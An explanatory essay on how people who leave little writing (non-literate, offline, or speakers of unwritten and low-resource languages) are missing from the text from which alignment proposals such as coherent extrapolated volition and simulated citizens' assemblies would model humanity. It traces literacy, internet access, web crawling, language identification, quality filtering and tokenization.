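# Oral, non-literate and low-resource language communities in models of humanity built from text

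## Building a model of humanity from its writing

In some proposals for AI alignment, the project of making AI systems pursue what people value, a system would build a model of humanity and use it to work out what people want. The model would represent people and how they influence one another. Text is the obvious material for it because today's language models learn mostly from text, but people leave very unequal amounts of writing. A newspaper columnist may leave several million words, while a herder whose community argues, judges and remembers by speech may leave none. A system that learns about people from writing would then have only other people's words from which to estimate what she would want.

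The most ambitious of these proposals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a superintelligent AI should start by acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had spent longer growing up together.

### The formula, and the clause about other people

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but if he knew the facts, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky calls that corrected wish Fred's volition. CEV is the attempt to find the corrected wish of everybody together.

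Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more covers cases like Fred choosing box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Thinking faster covers cases where another week of thought would lead a person to a simpler plan they preferred. Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition by imagining that Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. He leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Under the remaining clauses, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, with allowance for unpredictable or self-contradictory wishes. Which desires count, and whether to replace the whole procedure, also depend on people's extrapolated preferences.

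Growing up together is the difficult condition to implement. An AI could correct Fred's beliefs and extend his thinking while treating him as the only person in the world. Yudkowsky rules that out, partly because real people do not develop by making all their decisions alone in a padded cell, and partly because some of the forces that make people kinder are social and a solitary extrapolation would lose them. The AI therefore "must take a shot at extrapolating human interactions". He grants that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but thinks it is no more so than one person's volition.

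An error in the AI's model of one person spreads to its models of others. Suppose the AI models a columnist well and a herder poorly. When it extrapolates how the two would grow up together, the modeled herder never raises the objection that would have changed the columnist's mind, and she responds to the columnist's arguments as a newspaper reader would. After enough of these exchanges, its model of the columnist is wrong too.

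Nothing in the formula favors people who write. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a wiki about AI alignment, frames the question as what currently existing humans would want. Yudkowsky holds that even the AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He leaves open how the AI would learn about people, but writes that its knowledge might include "a complete readout of your brain-state, or an approximate model of ...". A brain readout would work as well for a herder who doesn't write as for a columnist, provided both were scanned. An approximate model has to be built from evidence, and if that evidence is text, the model of the herder would be far more speculative than the model of the columnist.

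### What a text-trained system could learn about Fred

Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky jokingly calls it the Islets of Langerhans, which are really clusters of cells in the pancreas. He uses Fred to show how far an extrapolation may have to depart from a person's current beliefs. Fred would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and by then he would have rejected so many of his people's beliefs that today's Fred might not recognize him. Still, some of his present wishes apply directly. He would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

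A text-trained system would probably predict correctly that Fred would object to the paperclips, even without any evidence about him, because nearly everyone who ever wrote anything would object too. It could also draw on what travelers, missionaries and anthropologists have written about other hunter-gatherers. But it would have nothing from Fred himself about what he and his neighbors quarrel about, who may speak when they settle a quarrel, or which beliefs he would drop on hearing a good reason. An extrapolation depends heavily on the last of these, because it has to predict how he would change.

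Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem. He warns that calling a procedure a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one, since somebody could give that name to a procedure that swaps Fred for a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. He also wants the AI to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. A language model gives no such warning by default. When prompted to answer as Fred, it will usually return a fluent paragraph, much like the one it returns for the columnist.

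A defender of CEV could reply that Yudkowsky doesn't need the first version to be exactly right. It only has to work well enough for the AI to ask which procedure humanity would prefer, and then adopt that one. Training text includes censuses and literacy surveys, so even a lopsided modeled humanity might conclude that it had left people out and that the AI should look for them. I think this counts in CEV's favor, but it only shows how the gap could be noticed. Yudkowsky also allows that different starting definitions may settle into different end points, each self-consistent. If the first model consists mostly of columnists, their preferences will determine how hard the AI looks for people missing from the text, such as herders.

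### How a language model learns from a corpus

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions. In pretraining, developers run it over a training corpus, a huge collection of text cut into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the values so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is the average over the corpus of

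−log p(next token | the tokens before it).

If we group the texts in a corpus by the community that wrote them, the loss is a weighted sum, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each w is a community's share of the tokens and each L is the average loss on that community's texts. A community with a thousandth of the tokens has a weight of one thousandth, so the model can do well overall while predicting that community's texts badly. If a community has no texts in the corpus, its weight is zero, and the model's output about it depends on what outsiders wrote and on what its members share with people who did write, which is a good deal. What a model learns from one language or group often carries over to another, so a small share is less damaging than one would expect from the weights alone.

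Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers, using far fewer examples. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a pretrained model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable values) to write comments as particular people would. It did best after 10 training steps of 128 examples each, so at most 1,280 examples. That is too few to teach a model English, politics and ordinary human motives, which it had already learned in pretraining. Post-training therefore has much less to build on when a person comes from a community that barely appears in the pretraining data.

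### Leike's proposal: a simulated citizens' assembly

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) has no working implementation, but *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) outlines a four-step plan to start building towards it with language models. Jan Leike published the proposal on his blog while he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He models the plan on mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a policy question, discuss it and decide. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of small questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a certain joke. Leike wants a cheap approximation for those questions, and wants people to keep making the important decisions.

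1. Collect value questions. Hired workers pick out chatbot conversations in which the right answer depends on values: sensitive topics, gray areas in the content policy, default behavior that someone might dispute.
2. Record people deliberating. The developers hire people of varied backgrounds, who study the questions with an AI assistant, discuss them with one another and explain what they decided.
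3. Train a language model on these recordings to imitate each participant, given that participant's background.
4. Simulate and aggregate. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold the discussion, and some rule turns the result into an answer. Leike considers negotiation until the participants compromise, ranked voting, and quadratic voting, which lets minorities weigh more on matters that affect them most.

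Each copy simulates one participant, and its background distinguishes it from the others. Leike suggests that each human participant summarize in a page or two the experiences that shaped their views, such as upbringing, politics, firm moral convictions and formative events. He prefers this to demographic labels because people of the same age, sex and schooling often disagree. That seems right, but the summary has to be written. A herder who cannot write could tell her life story to an interviewer. Somebody would then have to translate her account, cut it to two pages and decide which parts explain her opinions.

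Leike rates his plan poorly on direct representation, because the people who record the deliberations influence the outcome far more than everyone else, and most people will never take part. In theory, anyone can influence pretraining by posting online, but he is unsure whether this influence would survive post-training, and he notes that many people dislike sharing their opinions there. (Others have no means of posting, which is the harder case.) He expects pretrained models to carry harmful stereotypes, which post-training can reduce only with much work, and to do worse on very niche views. He also fears that aggregation will reproduce existing power structures.

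Leike still hopes for indirect representation, in which the simulation could include perspectives that no recorded participant holds, even those of groups that do not exist. His example is an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's novels. I doubt that the example carries over to Fred. There is plenty of writing about Sweden, the 1950s, transgender lives and Greg Egan, so the model only has to combine what it has, but no writing covers some parts of Fred's description. Leike does insist on continual checks against real people, which he says work only if the backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the real discussion. To run these checks for an unrecorded community, somebody would have to go there.

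The plan also limits how much the simulated people grow up together. In CEV the extrapolated people keep developing, whereas Leike wants to capture the values people hold now and record new deliberations when real people have changed their minds, so that moral progress happens at human speed. His simulated participants should still learn and be persuaded within a single discussion. In 2023 he called this technically difficult.

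### How the simulation does with people who write

The DeepMind study is a partial trial of Leike's third step. Jarrett and colleagues used material from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, participants typed an opinion on a political question and then a critique of a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator. The researchers fine-tuned models to write each person's critique from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. One participant had warned that the rich would leave if a wealth tax was too severe. Before fine-tuning, the larger model wrote a critique that questioned the need for any such tax. After fine-tuning, its critique accepted the tax and included the participant's warning. When critiques from the fine-tuned models replaced all the real ones in a group, the final statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques.

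Another model produced the score by estimating each participant's agreement, so no participant confirmed the result. The simulated critic also always had the person's own typed opinion to start from. The researchers noticed that the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques, which makes a single bad imitation fairly harmless but would also leave an accurate imitation of an unusual person with little influence.

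The measure Leike cares about most is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decisions as a real one. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the materials and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records and put them through a similar sequence, using six language models. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after the debates all six models produced a majority for halting construction.

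Their separate test of interaction bears on Yudkowsky's clause. In debates on other policy questions, between 35% and 50% of agents changed position over three rounds, and the transcripts looked like people responding to one another. The researchers then reran the debates so that each agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on what other agents said, which makes these debates close to the padded cell.

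These agents had only five facts about each panel member (age, sex, province, occupation and party) and no training on recorded deliberations, so Leike's full design might do better. A shortage of writing is unlikely to explain these failures, because nearly all South Koreans can read and most are online, and Jang and colleagues also found a mismatch between American personas and American surveys in English. Any errors that a shortage of writing causes in simulating an oral community, one that keeps and passes on most of its knowledge, law and argument by speech, would probably add to these failures.

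### Four ways to be missing from the text

People can be absent from a training corpus for quite different reasons, and discussions of "the unrepresented" often run them together.

- Some people are non-literate: they cannot read or write a simple text in any language. Their language may be Hindi or Spanish, with an enormous written record to which they have added nothing.
- Some people speak a language that its speakers rarely write. Many of them are perfectly literate in another language, the one they learned at school, and they text and post in that one. The corpus then has their words but not the speech in which they quarrel, joke and hold meetings.
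- Some people write their language regularly, but on paper. Newspapers, hymn books, school exercises and letters exist, and few of them are in machine-readable form.
- Some people are offline. An elderly villager may read English fluently and never have posted a sentence.

A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable material, so the term covers both languages that are rarely written and those written mainly on paper. Such a language can have millions of speakers. Oral communities are also not uniformly non-literate, since some members may read well and own a phone.

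The groups overlap. Someone who speaks only an unwritten language is necessarily non-literate, but no other overlap is logically required. A non-literate person can send voice messages online every day, leaving hours of recorded speech but no text. An offline person can appear in a digitized court record, in a clerk's words. Poverty, distance and lack of schooling tend to push the same people into several groups, and Fred is in every group that can apply to him.

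Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different remedies. Scanning a newspaper archive adds text in a language whose speakers write on paper, but nothing from speakers who cannot write. An internet connection lets the villager post if she wants to. A literate speaker of an unwritten language could fill in Leike's two-page background in her school language, while her non-literate neighbor would need an interviewer and quite possibly a translator.

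## Who leaves written and digital records

The herder can add her own sentences to a training corpus only if she can write in a language with a script that people use and has an internet connection. She also needs the time, safety and standing to publish. UN agencies and linguists track literacy, scripts and internet connections. The best evidence on who goes on to publish comes from studies of Wikipedia and Twitter.

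### Literacy

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, counts people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short simple sentence about their everyday life (UNESCO Institute for Statistics, *SDG indicator metadata*, 2025). By that definition, 88% of people aged 15 and over were literate in 2024 (UN Statistics Division, *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, 2026), up from 86% in 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate is still 69%.

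UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million people lack basic literacy, concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. About 466 million of them, or 63%, are women, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026).

One simple sentence is an easy test of literacy. A woman who can write "my son is at school" may be unable to write a paragraph on why her brother should not inherit the well, which is the kind of text needed to model her values.

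Most countries do not test literacy, even with a simple sentence. A census taker asks about it, and often one member of the household answers for everyone. Data for India's *How India measures literacy* shows that the method affects the result. In India's 2004–05 National Family Health Survey, the literacy rate was 69% when an informant reported on the members of the household, but 63.4% when respondents had to read from a card. Enumerators for a 1991 survey tracked down people whose households had reported them literate although they had not studied past primary school. More than 10% said they were illiterate. The enumerators tested the others, and only 70% could both read and write with comprehension. So at most 63% of the group were literate (0.9 × 0.7).

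Applying that discount to a whole country would be wrong, because the survey is 35 years old and most of the mistakes are probably among people with little schooling. But these people are also the ones whose absence from the text is at issue here. Another weakness of the global figure is that UNESCO's statisticians calculate regional averages with a projection model.

The definition also doesn't specify which language a person must be able to write. Indian surveys accept any one language, and other countries' surveys do much the same. Someone who learned to write at school in one language but speaks another at home counts as literate, even if she has never seen her home language written down.

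### Languages with a script

Ethnologue's *How many languages in the world are unwritten?* counts 7,168 living languages, of which 4,178 (58%) have a developed writing system and 2,990 are "likely unwritten". These figures come from the 25th edition of Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of the world's languages. The 29th edition, published in 2026, still covers over 7,000 languages, according to Our World in Data's *living languages*.

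The word "likely" is important in that count. ScriptSource, a separate database of writing systems whose totals Omniglot reproduces, lists 3,661 languages as written, only 719 as known to be unwritten, and another 2,586 as uncertain. The two catalogues roughly agree on how many languages have been written down, but linguists don't know whether most of the rest have been.

Ethnologue warns that a language can have an alphabet that hardly anyone uses. A missionary or linguist may have devised it decades ago for a hymn book and a primer, and speakers may have kept writing to each other in the national language. So 4,178 is closer to an upper limit on the number of languages in which people regularly write than to an estimate of it.

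These figures also count languages rather than people, so a language with 300 speakers counts as much as one with 30 million. The 42% of languages without a known script are certainly not spoken by 42% of the world's people, because a few dozen large written languages account for most speakers. Converting either catalogue's total into a number of people would require speaker figures for each language.

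### Internet access

The UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. It counts anyone who has been online in the past three months, from any place and on any device, as a user. The gap is widest between high-income countries, where 93% of people are online, and low-income countries, where 32% are. Internet use is also more common in urban areas (82%) than in rural ones (63%), and among men (79%) than among women (74%).

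About seven in eight offline people live where a phone could connect. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population is within reach of at least a 3G network, so even if the other 3% are all offline, they are only an eighth of the 24% who are offline. Some people within coverage have no phone, since only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own one. Others can't afford the data. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of national income per head, about five times the global median of 1.2%. Some people presumably also find little online that they can read.

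ITU counts people as online if they have used the internet in the past three months, even if they only borrowed a relative's phone to watch a video, so its figures don't measure how many people write online. The count also includes people who use the internet more often but have unreliable or expensive access. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria who already used AI tools, a fairly well-connected group. Of the 385 whose answers the researchers could classify, 43.1% had trouble with infrastructure, which meant waiting for pages to load, retrying stalled queries, or giving up when an answer cost more in data than it was worth.

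Many people who are online lack the skills to create digital content. The UN Statistics Division reports that 84% of internet users have at least basic skills in communication, such as messaging, but only 59% have them in creating digital content. Only about 50 countries supply comparable data on skill levels, and those that report skills are unusually well connected, with a median of 92% of people online. The share of users with these skills is probably lower elsewhere. Most messaging is also private, so people who message often may add nothing to the public web.

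### Who writes the public web

Even among people who can publish, a small minority writes most of the content. In *Structural Differentiation in Social Media*, Sorin Matei and Brian Britt (2017) found that about 1% of Wikipedia's editors produced 77% of its content over its first ten years. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, the Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults, while the median user tweeted twice a month. Only 22% of American adults used Twitter, so about 2% of adults wrote 80% of these tweets, in a country where nearly everyone can read and has internet access.

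Wikipedia's writers are mostly educated men. In the Wikimedia Foundation's 2011 editor survey, roughly nine in ten respondents were men and about six in ten had a university degree. Such surveys can be skewed because people choose whether to answer them. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, tested for this in an earlier survey in which 12.7% of editors were women. They compared the Wikipedia readers who had answered it with those in a representative American poll and found that women had been less likely to respond. Correcting for this raised women's estimated share of editors to 16.1%.

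Women made up 65% of Pew's most active tweeters, so it would be a mistake to assume that men write most of everything online. Schooling is a more dependable predictor than sex. Twitter's users, like Wikipedia's editors, were better educated than the public, and they were also richer. On both platforms, a small share of users does much of the writing.

Few people with the means to write do so. Benjamin Collier and Julia Bear (2012) examined why fewer women than men contribute to Wikipedia in *Conflict, Criticism, or Confidence*, and their data strongly supported two explanations, the amount of conflict in Wikipedia's discussions and women's lower confidence about editing other people's work. Those are fairly mild versions of the problems of safety and standing. A tenant farmer who complains about her landlord in public may lose her field, and in many villages a young wife does not contradict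 her father-in-law in front of others, let alone strangers. Such women may hold firm opinions on these matters and express them regularly at home.

Developers do not survey the people whose pages they collect, so nobody knows how closely the people who wrote a whole training corpus resemble Wikipedia's editors or Twitter's heavy users. Books and newspapers add writers whom a publisher selected and usually paid, and that selection is unlikely to favor tenants.

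### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

Multiplying these figures does not give a reliable estimate of how many people are both literate and online. If 88% of people are literate and 76% are online, multiplying gives 67%. This is unreliable mainly because it assumes that literate people are no more likely than others to be online, when in fact the same people are often neither literate nor online. The figures also describe different populations: UNESCO's covers people aged 15 and over, ITU's covers everyone including infants, and Ethnologue's covers languages.

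Without independence, two percentages only set limits. If a share p of people meets one condition and a share q meets the other, then the share that meets both lies somewhere in the range

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share meeting both ≤ min(p, q).

Nigeria shows how wide the range can be. For the National Population Commission's *2024 Demographic and Health Survey*, interviewers spoke to 39,050 women aged 15 to 49 between December 2023 and May 2024. Of these women, 57% were literate and 26% had used the internet in the past 12 months. Here both figures describe the same women, and they are still compatible with very different countries:

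| Assumption | Literate and online | Literate, offline | Online, non-literate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 0% | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Independence | 15% | 42% | 11% | 32% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 26% | 31% | 0% | 43% |

The top row is highly implausible, since it would mean that no woman who could read had been online in a year. The true figure probably lies between the other two rows, because schooling and money raise both literacy and internet use. It is unlikely to equal the bottom row, because some women who can't read use phones for voice messages and video. The survey asked each woman about both literacy and internet use, so anyone with the individual records could replace the range with a single number.

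The share of women who meet both conditions rises from 15% in the independence row to 26% in the bottom row, and the share who meet neither rises from 32% to 43%. Multiplying the percentages therefore understates both the share of women who could write online and the share who are furthest from doing so.

This overlap also affects how much a literacy campaign would achieve. Suppose a campaign taught every woman in the survey to read and write, and internet use did not change. If literacy and internet use were independent beforehand, the share of women both literate and online would rise from 15% to 26%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the share would stay at 26%, because every woman online could already read.

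National averages do not show how narrow the range is in some places. In Kebbi, a state in the northwest, 3% of women had used the internet in the past year, compared with 72% in Lagos. At most 3% of women in Kebbi can therefore be both literate and online, whatever the literacy rate. Even a corpus that gathered Nigerian women's public writing in strict proportion to who was online would come mostly from places like Lagos.

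Even 26% is a generous estimate of the share of women who leave public text. Only 3% of the women read a newspaper at least once a week, so many who can read evidently read little. If posting were as concentrated among Nigerian women as Pew found among American Twitter users, about 2.6% of all women in this age group would write four-fifths of the women's public posts. This figure is only illustrative, because Pew studied another country and a single platform. The survey also excludes women over 49, including the grandmothers who settle disputes in many communities.

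### Who entered the older record

Some people who never wrote appear in written records because a clerk wrote down what they said or owed. Language models get much of their information about the past of communities that did not write from digitized archives and the history books based on them. CEV covers people alive now, but their claims to land, office and respect often depend on that past.

The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gave the standard account of how people drop out of such records in *Silencing the Past* (1995). He placed the losses at four moments: when people make sources, assemble them into archives, retrieve them to tell stories, and later decide which stories matter. At each moment, the people doing the work have more power than most of those they might record. The losses are therefore not random, and a person who drops out at the start cannot come back in later.

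Records from a village in the Pyrenees show how much the first two moments can depend on luck. Between 1318 and 1325 a bishop, Jacques Fournier, questioned peasants from Montaillou and nearby places about heresy. They answered in Occitan and his scribes wrote in Latin. Fournier later became pope, his register ended up in the Vatican's library, and Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie used it for *Montaillou* (1975), a detailed history of how shepherds and their neighbors lived and talked. These peasants are unusually well documented because the Church suspected them of heresy, and they gave their answers to a man who could have them burned. Orthodox villagers elsewhere, whom no inquisitor questioned, left nothing comparable.

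Missions recorded baptisms and marriages, and so mostly their converts. Colonial tax offices listed heads of household, who were usually men. Colonial courts heard people who had a dispute and the standing to bring it, often through an interpreter. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), Martin Chanock argued that much of what officials in colonial Malawi and Zambia recorded as customary law was the version put forward by chiefs and older men, who were trying to keep control of women and of younger men's labor. A model trained on those files would learn the older men's version without any sign that others disputed it.

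Trouillot's main example is more hopeful. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an African-born officer in the Haitian Revolution who kept fighting the French after his rival Henry Christophe joined them. Christophe later rejoined the rebellion, had Sans Souci killed, became king, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near the place of the killing. Historians wrote a good deal about the palace, which many traced to Frederick the Great's at Potsdam, but very little about the man. Trouillot restored him to the history by giving evidence already in print more weight than earlier historians had. He could do this because someone had written down Sans Souci's name, which is not true of most of the men who fought under him.

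## How languages are lost between the web and the training set

Suppose the herder is Fulani, from the West African Sahel, and his nephew can write. The nephew listens to the elders settle a quarrel over grazing, types up what they said in Fulfulde, the Fulani language, and posts it on a public web page. Before a language model can train on his account, a crawler has to find the page, software has to identify the language, and the text has to pass filters for quality and duplication. A tokenizer then splits it into tokens. Engineers built most of these tools for large written languages, and a small language can lose text at every step.

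### What the crawler finds

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that downloads a new sample of the web about once a month and publishes it for free. According to Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), CC-MAIN-2026-30 contains 2.14 billion pages. The crawler finds new pages largely through links, so it will probably miss a page that no other site links to. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. It has asked volunteers for addresses of pages in other languages, and reported in 2025 that 67 people had supplied over 4,700 in about a year. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but 67 people is a small group to correct the language balance of a sample this large.

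According to the Indian newspaper Mint, about 40.6% of the pages in the July release whose language the software could identify are in English, and 0.0046% are in Assamese, which about 15 million people in northeastern India speak. The English figure is correct. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) gives 40.5782%, taken from Common Crawl's own statistics, along with 1.3455% for Turkish, 0.7039% for Persian and 0.6548% for Arabic. The only source for the Assamese figure is a Mint item that an advertiser paid for, but the figure is plausible because other languages have even smaller shares. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which presents a language test for AI models, estimates 0.0001% each for Fijian and for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, or about 2,000 pages each in a release of this size.

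Dividing pages by speakers makes the shares easier to compare:

pages per speaker = share of pages × 2.14 billion ÷ number of speakers.

In the table below, the English and Arabic shares come from Mortazavi and colleagues. Both figures for Gujarati, a language of western India, come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, which covers the August release, also 2.14 billion pages. Software compiled Keenable's page and nobody has audited it, so the last row is provisional. The remaining shares and speaker counts come from Burkert and colleagues, who include second-language speakers.

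| Language | Share of pages | Speakers | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.37% | 5.5 million | 1,440 |
| English | 40.58% | 1.5 billion | 580 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 200 million | 120 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 million | 38 |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 32 million | 35 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | 65.5 million (native only) | 4 |

Finnish has nearly 350 times as many pages per speaker as Gujarati. English has fewer pages per speaker than Finnish because most of its 1.5 billion speakers learned it as a second language and many of them rarely write it. If Mint's figure is right, Assamese has six or seven pages per 1,000 speakers. These numbers are approximate because the shares come from slightly different releases and a page can contain anything from a sentence to a book.

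Javanese seems to be in a similar position to Gujarati. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has 69 million speakers and a minimal online presence, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large online presence. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) lists Javanese among the few local languages of Indonesia with more than 10 megabytes of Wikipedia text, which it calls a tiny amount. But Khanna and Li's headline claim, that about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers are effectively invisible online, can't be right, because only about 400 languages have even one million speakers. Their "invisible giants" are languages with above-median vitality and below-median digital presence, and the median language has only several thousand speakers.

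In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler presents a chart of speakers against web addresses and concludes that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The Indonesian and Arabic rows above are consistent with this. He also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, which is higher than its 41% of pages in Common Crawl and close to its 49.5% of websites in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

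OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, gives a far lower estimate of English's share of web pages, 20%, and puts Chinese at 19%. Burkert and colleagues' figures for Common Crawl are 41% and 5%. OBDILCI's numbers are partly extrapolations, but if they are near the truth, the crawl doubles the share of English and cuts that of Chinese by three quarters. Much of the apparent shortage of writing in a language may then result from incomplete crawling.

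### Guessing the language

Web pages often carry a wrong language tag or none, so corpus builders run a program that guesses the language from the text. Common Crawl's statistics rely on CLD2, which can identify 160 languages, about 2% of those still in use. A page in any other language is labelled as one of the 160 or left unlabelled. Even for languages on the list, the statistics don't show whether a low share reflects few pages or misidentified ones. Keenable's table shows Kashmiri, which has millions of speakers, at 0.0000% of pages. Perhaps the crawler found almost nothing in Kashmiri, or perhaps CLD2 mislabelled it as Urdu, which uses a very similar script. The published shares also count only a page's main language, so a Fulfulde story surrounded by French menus may count as French.

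Newer programs cover many more languages, but small languages pose a statistical problem for them. Let s be a language's share of all pages, r the fraction of its pages that the program recognizes, and f the fraction of all other pages that the program wrongly assigns to it. The fraction of the resulting collection that really is in the language is

precision = rs ÷ (rs + f(1 − s)).

A very good program might have r = 0.95 and f = 0.0001, so that it mislabels one foreign page in 10,000. Its precision is above 99.9% for English, but only 30% for a language with Mint's Assamese share, s = 0.000046, so seven in ten pages labelled "Assamese" are in another language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Isaac Caswell and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Google. The identifiers covered up to 1,629 languages and did well on test sentences, but when people checked the text they had gathered from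 the web, only around 5% was in the right language for many of the smaller languages.

For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022), volunteers read samples from 205 single-language collections in five widely used corpora. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in a significant fraction of the rest, fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. A developer could have trained a model on these collections and reported that it covered the languages they were labelled with.

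Identification has improved since then, but closely related languages are still hard to tell apart. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) focuses on such cases, including Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, and the two written standards of Norwegian. Language communities helped build Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages.

The usual way to clean a contaminated collection is to keep only pages that the program labels with high confidence, but this also removes genuine pages. For many small languages, the main labeled examples are Bible translations, so the program will give its highest confidence scores to text that resembles scripture. The nephew's page quotes elders, spells words by ear and mixes in French, so it is the kind of page that a strict threshold removes.

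### Filters built around edited English

The next step is quality filtering, because most of what a crawler collects is menus, advertisements and spam. Early filters used simple rules. For its C4 corpus, Google kept only lines that ended in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. For its Gopher model, DeepMind required an average word length of three to ten characters and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "of". These rules did little harm in corpora meant to be English. If applied unchanged to other languages, they would remove most Hindi sentences, which usually end in a vertical bar, and much Greenlandic text, whose words are often longer than ten letters. Thai has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would read a whole phrase as one word.

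Even within one language, such filters remove some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, an English dataset that excludes any page containing a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms and slurs. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The classifier's labels are uncertain, but errors in them would not easily explain so wide a gap. The paper also found that India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many of the pages as the United States.

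In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the learned filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier that favors pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They ran it on American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not track factual accuracy or literary prizes, so the classifier seems to favor a style more than merit.

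No comparable study exists for Fulfulde, but the builders of newer corpora have at least dropped the English thresholds. For FineWeb2, an open corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues (2025) derived separate thresholds for more than 1,000 languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes this approach as requiring a great deal of computing and instead uses anomaly detection, which measures several features of each document and drops documents that look unusual. This avoids an English standard, but the result depends on what is usual in the collection, so if most pages in a language are Bible chapters, the filter may drop an argument about grazing.

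Deduplication follows, since a model trained on the same text hundreds of times tends to memorize it. A common method breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words and compares the sets of runs, A and B, from two pages. If the overlap |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B| is above a cutoff, often around 0.75 or 0.8, the program keeps only one page. This mostly helps small languages, because it stops a single copied hymn from filling a collection, but it can also delete pages that aren't copies. Two short notices on the same village website may share a long header and footer and differ in only a few sentences, and a program that fails to strip them will treat the notices as duplicates.

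### Tokens and scripts

The tokenizer splits the surviving text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 to 200,000 entries. Developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the character strings that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens, and English averages four or five characters per token. A script that barely occurs in the sample has no entries of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store each character.

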